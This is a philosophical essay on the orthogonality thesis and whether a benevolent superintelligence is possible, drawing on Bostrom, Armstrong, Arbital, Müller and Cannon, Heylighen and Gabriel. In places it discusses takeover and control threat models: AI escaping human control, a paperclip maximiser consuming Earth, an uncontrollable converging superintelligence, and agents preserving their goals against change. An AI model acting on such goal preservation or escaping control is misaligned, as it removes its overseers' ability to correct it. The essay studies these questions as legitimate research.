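# Is a benevolent superintelligence possible? What the orthogonality thesis shows and what it leaves open

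## Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) holds, roughly, that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any goal. Knowing how intelligent a machine is therefore gives very little information about its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and later writers quote his wording of it. The name comes from geometry, where two axes are orthogonal if they meet at right angles, and a point's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

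Most people who cite the orthogonality thesis use it as a warning. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the usual argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI endangers humanity's existence. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts the Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

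A benevolent superintelligence would want people's good for its own sake. Such a system is possible only if great intelligence and good goals can occur together, and the orthogonality thesis is a well-known reason for thinking they can. How strong this reason is depends on what the thesis's terms mean.

### Intelligence as a skill

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a given result, whether or not the result is worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom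 takes no position on that, because the man could still predict and plan flawlessly, which is enough to make him intelligent in the sense the thesis needs. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a later defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be the better word and keeps "intelligence" only out of custom.

Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by Häggström, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that ethics is one of those domains, so a superintelligence must reason about ethics far better than people do, and would surely notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. They argue that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The system that escapes human control has general intelligence, which includes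 the ability to reflect on goals, while the system that can have any goal at all has only instrumental intelligence.

Häggström answers that all reasoning serves some goal, so there is no separate, non-instrumental intelligence for the argument to leave out. An AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go can consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer games won, the proposition is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept it. This answer works only if moral words get their meaning from the agent's own goal. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, leaves part of the question unsettled.

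The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a reply that does not need that assumption. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and always answer correctly when asked what it ought to do, yet have no desire to do it. This seems the better reply, since it grants everything Müller and Cannon claim about ability and leaves open whether a superintelligence would want to act morally.

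Refusing to call an agent "intelligent" because its ends are senseless does not change what it can do. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment and other subjects, makes this point with the example of a machine that can build Dyson spheres (structures that capture the energy output of a whole star).

### Final goals, instrumental goals and alignment

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. A paperclip maximiser would want steel and electricity only because they help it make paperclips. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a claim about instrumental goals: agents with very different final goals will tend to share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. Conduct can therefore be a poor guide to final goals, since a benevolent system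 and a paperclip maximiser might both spend years doing physics.

What counts as having a goal is less clear. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. How well this test fits current AI is uncertain. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have.

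That ignorance has affected the meaning of "alignment". In the broad sense, alignment means giving AI systems goals and behaviour that their makers, or people in general, would endorse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition that also covers goals, values and behaviour, but notes that current research in practice deals only with behaviour, so the working definition has become "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a still narrower definition, under which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out its users' tasks, which makes alignment a matter of competence. These differences matter because the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals. A paperclip maximiser could behave as intended for as long as good behaviour led to more paperclips, and it would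 count as aligned throughout under the behavioural definition.

### The thesis and its hedges

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then qualifies this claim, saying that an agent at any level of intelligence could "in principle" have any final goal, and he attaches the words "more or less" to both the intelligence and the goal.

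"Possible agents" means every agent that could exist without contradiction, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Bostrom describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small cluster. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds are close together in that space. An artificial mind could lie far outside the cluster and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Because the orthogonality thesis covers the whole space, a single design with restricted goals does not refute it. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily make it care about creating diamonds in the world, but another design might care about that.

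The words "in principle" limit the claim to what is possible, so the thesis is weaker than many summaries of it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that instilling a chosen goal may be far from easy in practice. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, one participant objected that the post treated goals and intelligence as independent, when the thesis is only that they can be.

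Bostrom's statement of the thesis uses "more or less" twice. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, read the repetition as a sign that he meant to describe what we should typically expect to be possible, not to lay down an infallible principle. For intelligence, the hedge matters mostly at the low end, where a system may be too simple to hold an elaborate goal. Armstrong points out that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so the substantive claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He also sets aside the suggestion of movement in Bostrom's phrase "freely vary". His version is about which combinations are possible, and leaves open whether an agent could move from one to another.

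### The admitted exceptions

"Taken literally", Armstrong writes, the thesis "is false". Its defenders accept several kinds of exception.

Some goals are too complex for a given agent to hold. Bostrom's example is a very unintelligent system with very complex motivations, which would not fit in its memory. Armstrong adds that even a powerful agent could not work with a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes twenty years to consult each time the agent checks what it wants.

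Other goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, so the agent's goal and its intelligence cannot vary independently. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement for a consistent reasoning system is a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Which sentence the agent wants to prove depends on how intelligent the agent is, so the sentence changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent.

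The simplest self-defeating goal is a wish to be stupid. Bostrom notes that an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong grants that such an agent might start at any level of intelligence, but finds it hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. A goal can also favor lower intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient.

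Defenders of the thesis disagree about contradictory goals. Arbital excludes the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, since nobody could pursue it successfully. It similarly treats goals that are consistent but hopelessly hard to compute, such as forcing a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe to equal zero. Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent can have an impossible goal. An agent that wanted to disprove a basic rule of classical logic would soon see that it had to show classical logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The disagreement is mostly about whether the thesis concerns having a goal or being good at achieving it. Arbital also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

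All these exceptions depend on a goal's size, self-reference or coherence, or on the kind of reasoning it demands, and not on whether it is kind or cruel. A goal that was good for people would be an exception only if it had one of these defects.

### The weak form and the strong form

For the goals that remain, Arbital uses a story to distinguish two claims of very different strength. In the story, aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a plan with a high number. They would also keep harvesting food, because starving people make few paperclips. So intelligent beings can work out how to make many paperclips without any special intellectual difficulty.

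The weak form of the thesis is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent would pursue it for its own sake, without being paid. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or lacking in self-knowledge. An agent that simply wants paperclips could work out how to make them at least as well as people paid by the aliens could.

The weak form could hold while the strong form fails. This would happen if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because a defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect also damaged its science and strategy. Such an agent could exist, but beings who made paperclips for pay would outperform it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, thought some failure like this plausible enough that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He suggested that systems with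 more complex goals might have to do slightly more work to pursue them. He also thought such a handicap was more likely to affect agents with human values than agents that want paperclips, which would make a failure of the strong form bad news for anyone hoping for a benevolent superintelligence. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the weak form, though he hesitated to put 99% on that either.

Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" in a different sense. Their strong thesis is that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, and their weak thesis is that each pairing is possible in some environment. This distinction matters when an agent has rivals powerful enough to make it change its goals, and it is separate from Arbital's question about efficiency.

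### A claim about which agents could exist

On either reading, the thesis concerns the range of possible designs, not which of them people will build. Dung illustrates how much this leaves open with a hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. If Railton is right, systems that become superintelligent might by default become moral along the way. As Dung observes, a superintelligence could then be very likely to have good goals, and the orthogonality thesis would, strictly speaking, still be true. But much of the warning that people draw from the thesis would no longer apply.

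Several recent criticisms count against a prediction of this sort. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence is tied to what an organism needs, but it presents the thesis itself as a claim about what an agent could do "in theory". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, distinguishes logical possibility from empirical reality. It argues that among agents that arise and compete in rich environments, those whose goals favour the growth of intelligence have a systematic advantage. That challenges the strong form and forecasts that rest on it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, criticises some advocates for defending the modest claim about possibility, then writing as though they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost no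 relationship and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. The criticism is fair where people do this.

The orthogonality thesis is also not a form of moral relativism, the view that no morality is better justified than another. Arbital explains why with the example of a paperclip maximiser, a machine that computes how many paperclips each action would produce and acts on the answer. The machine does not hold a rival theory of ethics, so its conduct is no evidence about what is right.

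Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts, and that fully grasping them may move anyone to act on them. The thesis could still hold, because an agent might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts fully. He draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent with a strong enough standing desire could act on that desire instead. The thesis does conflict with a much more ambitious moral theory, on which what is right must motivate every mind that understands it, however that mind is built.

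Because the orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, it conflicts both with the claim that every superintelligence must be good and with the claim that none can be. The first claim assumes that enough intelligence brings moral wisdom and that moral wisdom brings good will, but it is false if even one possible superintelligence has a paperclip goal. The second assumes that all superintelligences will end up caring only about their own survival. One possible superintelligence with a human-compatible goal, meaning a final goal whose pursuit would be good for people or at least leave them safe and free, would be a counterexample. The thesis implies that both kinds of superintelligence are possible, provided that the human-compatible goal is not one of the exceptions.

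## The argument from orthogonality to a benevolent superintelligence

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis set aside goals that nobody could pursue, goals that contradict themselves and goals too complex for an agent to hold. If the thesis is true of the goals that remain, a short argument leads from it to a superintelligence that would be good for people:

1. For any final goal that is tractable, coherent and of feasible complexity, a superintelligence with that goal could exist.
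2. At least one human-compatible goal is tractable, coherent and of feasible complexity.
3. Therefore a superintelligence with a human-compatible goal could exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. But the conclusion falls slightly short of benevolence. A superintelligence that wanted only to study distant stars and leave the Earth undisturbed would have a human-compatible goal without caring about anyone. For the argument to show that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, the goal in premise 2 has to be people's good for its own sake. That goal is harder to specify than leaving the Earth alone, so this version of the argument needs a stronger premise 2.

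Arbital counts a goal as tractable if and only if an agent could work out which actions in the outside world would achieve it. If "tractable" instead meant "such that a superintelligence could have it", Premise 1 would be trivial. On Arbital's definition, Premise 1 could turn out to be false. If superintelligences with some goal had special trouble making sure that they would keep pursuing it, or working out what kind of successor would share it, that would be evidence against the thesis, and defenders could not explain it away by calling the goal intractable.

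Arbital supports premise 2 with a variant of its story about aliens who pay for paperclips. Suppose someone offers you a billion dollars to be nice to a particular person. If you could say what being nice to that person would involve, and name a physically achievable way to do it, then some possible AI could do the same thing without being paid. Most of us could earn the money, for instance by curing the person's illness or asking what they want. Being nice to everyone at once is harder, and it is a further question whether human values are coherent enough to guide it.

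### One instance is enough

The orthogonality thesis covers nearly all goals, while the conclusion that a benevolent superintelligence is possible requires only one superintelligence with one human-compatible goal. The conclusion is therefore much weaker than the thesis and could be true even if the thesis is false. For example, if no highly intelligent agent could go on wanting paperclips or anything else as pointless, the thesis would be false. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would still be possible, as long as it did not find flourishing pointless too.

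The thesis could also be true of almost every goal and still fail for the goals people care about. Bostrom's hedge, "more or less any final goal", allows for unspecified exceptions. If premise 1 said only that most feasible goals are compatible with superintelligence, the argument would fail, because human-compatible goals might be among the exceptions. As we saw, Christiano suspects that human values are a likelier exception than the goal of making paperclips. So a defender of the argument must either hold that premise 1 has no exceptions among feasible goals or find some reason to think that human-compatible goals in particular are not among the exceptions.

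The argument for a benevolent superintelligence needs a weaker premise than the usual warning about superintelligence does. To conclude that AI is dangerous, one has to show that systems with bad goals are reasonably likely, not just possible. The argument for a benevolent superintelligence concludes only that such a system is possible, so a premise about what is possible is enough. It doesn't show how probable a benevolent superintelligence is.

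### Friendly AI

The idea that a superintelligence could have good goals is older than the name "orthogonality thesis". Eleven years before Bostrom's paper, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He meant systems that can make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. He ruled out designs that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought they would fail in the long run. His approach therefore required great intelligence and good goals in the same system.

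Yudkowsky thought this possible because he traced selfishness to evolution. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human instincts and emotions evolved around the self. An AI that did not evolve has no reason to be self-centred. He describes a self-centred goal system as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". To illustrate, he imagines someone pointing at a young AI and telling it to look, and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. If asked about its own welfare, the AI would not understand what the question referred to. To the worry that AIs will serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he replies, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

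This removes one obstacle to a benevolent superintelligence, but it doesn't make a superintelligence benevolent. Kindness is an evolved trait too, and Yudkowsky argues that complex evolved traits don't appear in a program by themselves. He also assumes that human drives have no way into the machine, but today's large language models have one, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. If the models can pick up human values from that text, they can presumably pick up human selfishness as well.

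For a year or two, Yudkowsky's philosophy had depended on the possibility of an "objective morality", which he defines as a set of purely factual statements that would convince any general intelligence to pursue a certain goal. Such a morality would have made it unnecessary to design good goals. He writes that people want a meaning of life that one could explain to a rock. By 2001 he thought objective morality probably did not exist, though he would take it if he could get it. Without it, people have to build good goals into an AI.

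He did argue that the programmers have at least one definite target, as long as 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out humanity would be bad. Whether the programmers can hit it "is another question, but at least the target exists". This is an early form of premise 2, and a modest one, because almost everyone can agree that extinction is bad even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

Arbital later made the link between orthogonality and good AI explicit. It says the thesis matters because two policy-relevant claims depend on it. The first is "It is possible to build a nice AI." The second is that people can try to build a nice AI and fail, and that the AI they end up with will not then decide to be nice on its own. People who use the thesis only as a warning leave out the first claim.

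### Does the size of the space of minds prove too much?

The first argument in Arbital's roughly chronological list of arguments for orthogonality is the size of the space of possible minds. Suppose that a million bits are enough to describe any mind in some large class. There are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions. A claim that none of these minds has a certain property is false if even one of them has it, so the claim has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. Denying that a benevolent superintelligence is possible therefore looks rash.

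The problem with the argument is that it works for any property. Arbital itself raises the objection that it would equally show that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but we would expect them to be weak, to have other defects, or to be hard to specify. A sceptical commenter on the entry gives the example of powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If such an agent will pay a little for each swap, a trader can keep swapping with it until it has no money left. Yet the space of minds is surely large enough to contain powerful agents like this, if size is all that matters.

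The same commenter compares the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many integers, but a theorem guarantees that each one greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorisation (60, for example, is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5). The commenter thinks there may well be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

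This objection succeeds against the argument from size alone. Arbital concedes that to someone who doubts the thesis, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of it, and a reply to the commenter calls the argument an intuition pump. It is useful against people who assume that AIs will all be alike, but it cannot establish premise 1. That requires arguments that apply to goals but not equally to false arithmetic.

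The main difference is that believing 2 + 2 = 5 will make a mind miscount its tools and miscalculate the load on a bridge, while changing only what a mind wants can leave its predictions as they were. In a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong (2012), *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, one participant said he would not expect to be able to build a working AI, even a very simple one, that thought 1 + 1 = 3, but that he could build simple AIs that used arithmetic for widely different ends. His example is simultaneous localisation and mapping, which lets a robot map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The technique works for a robot that searches for people to rescue them and for one that hunts people down.

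Arbital's other arguments do not carry over to arithmetic either. One is that a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent agent would both do science as a means to their ends. Neither needs curiosity for its own sake, because each can see as well as we can which knowledge will be useful later. Neither therefore has an advantage over the other as a scientist, but an agent that believes false arithmetic is at a disadvantage against both.

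Another argument is that an agent able to modify itself would have a reason to keep its goals. If it wants paperclips, a later self with other wants would make fewer of them. The same reasoning doesn't extend to beliefs the agent is uncertain about. An agent that thinks the sky is very probably green, and possibly blue, has every reason to check a sensor and update, even though it currently thinks "the sky is blue" is probably false. It has no corresponding reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor.

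Theorists have also written formulas for idealised agents that leave the goal up to the designer. There is no obvious similar formula that lets the designer choose what the agent thinks 2 + 2 equals and still produces an otherwise effective agent.

The replier tells the sceptical commenter that the argument from self-modification does not support circular preferences, and that nothing important depends on them anyway. If we consider only agents without circular preferences, "a friendly one should still exist, a paperclip maximizer should still exist."

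The commenter replied that an agent may try to preserve its goals without being able to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might keep them and be weaker for it. The commenter added that the formulas for idealised agents assume unlimited computing power, so they cover a wider range of minds than the ones we care about. These points are fair, and we cannot rule out a theorem that limits the goals of powerful agents that people could physically build. But such a theorem would defeat the argument for a benevolent superintelligence only if it excluded every human-compatible goal. Ruling out circular preferences would do that only if what is good for people were itself circular.

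### Does intelligence bring values with it?

Some critics attack premise 1 more directly by arguing that intelligence of the relevant kind comes with values, or at least with the ability to change them. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) consider four ways to defend the thesis for an agent with general intelligence. The defender could say that such agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but still not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four defenses because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand, for example, could come to reject that goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that the thesis needs "very substantial new arguments" to cover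 general intelligence.

People show that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals. This would undermine Premise 1 only if every such agent had to revise them, and people also reflect on their goals and keep them. The objection is weaker still against human-compatible goals, because Müller and Cannon expect reflection to move an agent towards ethics, and an agent that already wanted people's good would seem to have less to revise. They do mention, however, that the most ethical course might be to end the human species. If so, reflection could turn a benevolent superintelligence against us.

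Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, contains a more ambitious objection. Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that stop a bad action before it kills them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Such mechanisms also determine what an animal notices, so vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together, and Heylighen concludes that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden".

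Heylighen thinks this is true of any agent in the real world, not just animals, because every such agent faces the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences to consider. An AI choosing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10^2000 possible answers. An agent therefore needs some way to determine what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values provide it.

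Heylighen argues that large language models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb human values in the process. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will complete the sentence with a word such as "wrong", because that is what people write. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models. If someone forced one to maximise a single quantity, such as paperclips, it would lose its sense of relevance and run into the frame problem again.

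I think the chess example counts against Heylighen, or at least against the last step of his argument. Müller and Cannon point out that superintelligent game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, already exist. These systems pursue a single goal without examining every sequence of moves, because they learn which positions are promising. So an agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but this can be a sense of what is relevant to whatever goal it has. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules and that the same method won't work in an open one. That is an empirical question, and his calculations don't settle it, since they only rule out exhaustive search.

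Even if Heylighen is right, the conclusion about human-compatible goals still holds. On his account, the orthogonality thesis would fail for agents with a single rigid goal, such as making paperclips, but intelligence could still be combined with something close to human values, which he thinks language models acquire. He would also rule out a benevolent superintelligence that maximises a single measure of human welfare, because he thinks a flexible agent needs many values that hold one another in check. The language models he describes are not benevolent in the sense used here either. He holds that they have no goals of their own and take their goals from the user's prompt, so they do not want people's good or anything else for its own sake.

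### What alignment needs from the thesis

Work on alignment makes sense if how people build a superintelligence affects its final goals, and if at least some of the possible goals are good. Orthogonality would allow both conditions to hold. The table compares it with its main rivals, convergence and incompleteness. Convergence is the claim that all superintelligences end up with one of a small set of final goals, whatever their makers do. Incompleteness is the claim that some large categories of final goals are impossible for any superintelligence that people could build.

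| If this is true | A benevolent superintelligence is | Alignment work is |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | possible, and so is a hostile or indifferent one | worthwhile, because the design decides |
| Convergence on goals that are good for people | certain, once there is a superintelligence | unnecessary, at least for the final outcome |
| Convergence on goals that are bad for people | impossible | futile, and the only safe course is not to build a superintelligence |
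| Incompleteness, with human-compatible goals still open | possible | worthwhile, because the design decides within a narrower range |
| Incompleteness, with human-compatible goals closed | impossible | futile for superintelligence, though perhaps useful for weaker systems |

Alignment is worthwhile in two of the five cases, and orthogonality is only one of them. Alignment researchers need it to be possible for a superintelligence to have human-compatible goals, and they need the goals it ends up with to depend on its design. They would lose nothing they wanted if a superintelligence could not have the goal of maximizing paperclips, or many other goals.

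The orthogonality thesis is not enough to show that people could build a benevolent superintelligence, because they will only be able to use some of the possible designs. Arbital uses "implementation dependence" for the claim that the development methods open to people are varied enough to produce both AIs with the intended values and AIs without them. It treats this claim, and not orthogonality itself, as the core of the case that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible. The opposite view, "pragmatic inevitability", is that almost all the methods people could use lead to systems that behave as if they were pursuing the same goal.

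Orthogonality and pragmatic inevitability could both be true. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Wei Dai suggests that the only practical way to build a superintelligence may be to evolve one, or to copy the minds of the smartest people into computers and let them modify themselves. Either method might severely limit the goals of the result. Superintelligences with other goals would still be possible in theory, but we would have no way to build them. The first row of the table would then be true and its last cell wrong. Wei Dai also wonders who the defenders of the purely theoretical thesis are arguing against, since he doubts that any AI researcher thinks a builder with unlimited computing power and intelligence would be unable to create superintelligences with diverse goals.

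### If every superintelligence found the true morality

Some moral realists hope that superintelligences will converge on good goals. A participant in the same discussion explains their reasoning. Morality is what one ought to do, so anyone who is right about morality and not weak-willed will act morally. A superintelligence will know more facts than we do, including moral facts, and may have a stronger will. They argue that it will therefore behave better than we do and eventually arrive at the true morality.

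Armstrong's post argues from this that if every superintelligence inevitably converges on the true morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent that, so the superintelligence is uncontrollable. He makes the claim more precise in a comment. The space of computable functions, roughly all the programs a computer could run, contains a class of programs that have some goal G. Self-improvement is a process that turns one program into another. Convergence means that this process leads from nearly any starting program to the class with goal G. The programmers can choose the starting program, but their choice makes almost no difference to the final goal.

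Armstrong aimed the point at philosophers who believe in moral convergence and doubt that AI could be very powerful. He said he knew quite a few people who believed both that superintelligence would find the true morality and that people could control it, because they had not put the two ideas together. The argument is a real difficulty for them.

Moral realists in general may not mind being unable to control a superintelligence. One commenter, JGWeissman, had assumed that they would call it uncontrollable and approve of whatever it did. On this view losing control is good, because control would only let people interfere with a being that knows better. Another commenter thought that the AI would simply do what you would have done if you were smart enough. A third compared it to an oracle that always answers correctly. Its makers can't get it to answer differently while it remains such an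 oracle, and nobody finds that sinister. I think the commenters are right that uncontrollability by itself is no objection to convergence. It becomes one only if we doubt that the true morality would be good for us. Müller and Cannon give some reason for doubt when they mention that morality might favour the end of our species. Convergence on the true morality could belong in either the second or the third row of the table.

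Even in the second row, builders would have some reasons to care about design. Eugine_Nier, another commenter on Armstrong's post, points out that a superintelligence might destroy the Earth before it had finished converging. On some theories, the true morality comes out of the interaction of many agents, so a single all-powerful one might never reach it. Someone else notes that people could still influence how a system gets to its end point. Another suggestion is that a paperclip maximiser would foresee the change in its goals and stop improving itself just below the level at which it would become moral. Eugine_Nier replies that it would have to know in advance where that level is. If it did, the result would be a very capable paperclip maximiser that had chosen to remain one.

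Anyone who believes that all superintelligences converge on the same goals, good or bad, also has to explain why they couldn't have others, as Yudkowsky argues in a comment under the post. A planning system generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by some criterion. If all superintelligences converge on one criterion, then it must be "mysteriously impossible" to build a superintelligent planner that uses any other. For example, someone who claims that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival has to explain why nobody could build a superintelligent planner that selects actions by how well they turn out for people.

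## What a human-compatible goal would be

Premise 2 of the argument for a benevolent superintelligence requires a feasible human-compatible goal, and leaving the Earth alone would easily qualify. The word "benevolent" may not name a single goal, though, because people use it for at least four things an AI might do: obey people, give them what they want, do what is good for them, or do what is morally right.

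### Four targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with. It could follow a person's literal instructions or the intentions behind them. It could satisfy the person's revealed preferences, shown by their behaviour, or their informed preferences, which they would have if rational and well informed. It could serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, or it could act on values and do what it morally ought to do. The six reduce to four targets, because the first two are both ways of obeying people and the next two are both ways of giving them what they want.

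Any two of the four can conflict. The case of the two boxes in this table comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and the others follow Gabriel's discussion.

| Targets in conflict | Case |
|---|---|
| Obeying people and giving them what they want | Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks box A contains it. The diamond is in box B. |
| Obeying people and promoting their good | A person with an addiction orders more of the drug that is harming them. |
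| Obeying people and doing what is right | Someone orders the AI to injure a rival. |
| Giving people what they want and promoting their good | A person who has had few opportunities has learned to want very little, and gets only that. |
| Giving people what they want and doing what is right | Most people in a town want to stop a neighbour's private sexual behaviour, which harms nobody. |
| Promoting people's good and doing what is right | Punishing an innocent scapegoat would prevent violence and benefit the society as a whole. |

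Better information would remove some of these conflicts. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. But Gabriel points out, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still want to harm themselves or others. Some philosophers, including Kant and Parfit, think that some ends are themselves irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel replies that this view is contested, and that those who hold it disagree about which ends are rational.

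A benevolent superintelligence aims to promote people's good. Three other goals could also be human-compatible, but only under certain conditions. Obeying people is good for them if their orders are good for them, and giving people what they want is good for them if they want the right things. Doing what is right is good for people unless morality requires a great sacrifice from them.

### What the billion-dollar test settles

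Arbital asks whether you could say how to be nice if you were offered a billion dollars, and we can ask the same about each of the four targets. Obedience passes easily, since anyone paid to follow orders knows what to do once an order arrives. Gabriel notes that a system working at superhuman speed may have to act before anyone can direct it. That makes obedience incomplete as a goal, but still coherent, because an AI without orders could wait for them.

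To give a friend what they want, you could ask them and watch what they choose. To promote their good, you could start with things that appear in most accounts of well-being, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships with other people. Gabriel thinks the disagreement about these is fairly narrow. To do what is right, you could start by not killing or stealing, but you would eventually reach a case where moral views differ. Gabriel's examples of reasonable moral views include giving priority to the worst-off, acting as a virtuous person would, and putting human relationships first, as Ubuntu philosophy in sub-Saharan Africa does.

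The test shows that an AI can have a good goal without a finished theory of value. Nurses and parents do people good without one, and an AI that wanted to do the same things could too. The test also shows that a vague goal can still be a goal to the extent that it is clear.

The payment test doesn't settle which goal counts as niceness. Aliens who pay you to make paperclips can count the paperclips, but anyone who pays you to be nice needs a standard for deciding whether you have earned the money, and the test doesn't supply one. Giving Fred box A is nice by one standard, and giving him box B is nice by another. The test helps least where a superintelligence would most need guidance, since nobody has ever had to decide how to use a galaxy for people's benefit. Arbital allows a superintelligent version of you to take the test, but greater intelligence guarantees only that this version would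 know how to bring about each outcome, not that it would know which outcome was nice.

How much of a human-compatible goal is clear depends on how consistent people's values are, how well they combine, and how far they apply to situations nobody can imagine.

### Inconsistent and changing values

A person's wants can contradict each other. Yudkowsky calls this "muddle" and gives the example of someone who would not want a banana if they got one but would complain indignantly if they didn't. In a more serious example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve and believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. An AI that gave Fred what he wanted would have to choose between his desire to kill Steve and his belief that he shouldn't kill out of hatred.

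If wants are only patterns in behaviour, there may be no fact about what a person wants. Gabriel cites the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who showed that many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of an agent's goals) will always fit the same observed behaviour. Choosing among them requires an assumption about how rational the person is.

Values also change over time. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a mistake. A superintelligence built in 1800 would have horrified the people of its time if it served the wants of 2000, but if it had permanently satisfied their own wants, it would have blocked changes that later people were glad of.

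Some of this change is superficial. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences, which depend on how a person currently understands the options, from values, the non-instrumental criteria they use to choose. Fred's preference for box A disappears when he learns where the diamond is, but his reason for choosing stays the same. The distinction explains changes that come from new information, but it is less convincing for the change between 1800 and 2000, when some people's criteria probably changed too.

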